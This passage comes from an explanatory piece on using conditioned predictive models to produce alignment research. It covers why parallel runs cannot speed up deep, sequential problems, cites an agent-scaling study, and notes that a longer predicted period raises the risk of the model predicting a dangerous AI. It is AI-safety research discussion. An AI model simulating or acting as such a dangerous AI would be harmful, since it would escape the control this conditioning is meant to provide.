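Extra runs, like extra people, can't shorten a chain of steps that depend on one another. None of the 300 market reports has to wait for another, but if every experiment in a research program depends on the one before, extra runs save almost no time.

Jermyn describes this as a contrast between broad and deep problems. Alignment is broad if it splits into many parts that separate runs can work on at once, and deep if it needs a long sequence of ideas, each building on the last. Each run can still include some sequential work, because the predicted researchers have the whole stated period. Five years of sequential work fits into one five-year run, but 20 years of it can't be split across four parallel runs.

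*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) found a similar difference between tasks when it compared 260 configurations of AI agents using the same amount of computation. Agents that coordinated without a central leader improved performance by 9.2% on web navigation, where they could explore in parallel. On planning tasks with steps that depended on one another, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by 39% to 70%. The 70% drop came from agents working independently, the arrangement most like separate requests. The experiments did not try to predict authorship, so they show only how dividing such work affects performance.

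Reasoning step by step within one request avoids some of this problem, because it gives the model more computation without showing it research that appeared overnight. Hubinger and colleagues think that using predictive models competitively will probably require such reasoning, but the user still has to ensure that the model is predicting a human reasoner.

For a deep problem, the only remaining option is to state a longer period, which raises the risk of a dangerous AI. To reduce that risk, Jermyn suggests adding a condition that slows AI development, such as a US ban on exporting AI chip designs. He expects this to delay chip manufacturing by a few years while factories are built in the United States. *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* leaves open how to link runs for longer sequential work without making each starting point rapidly less probable.
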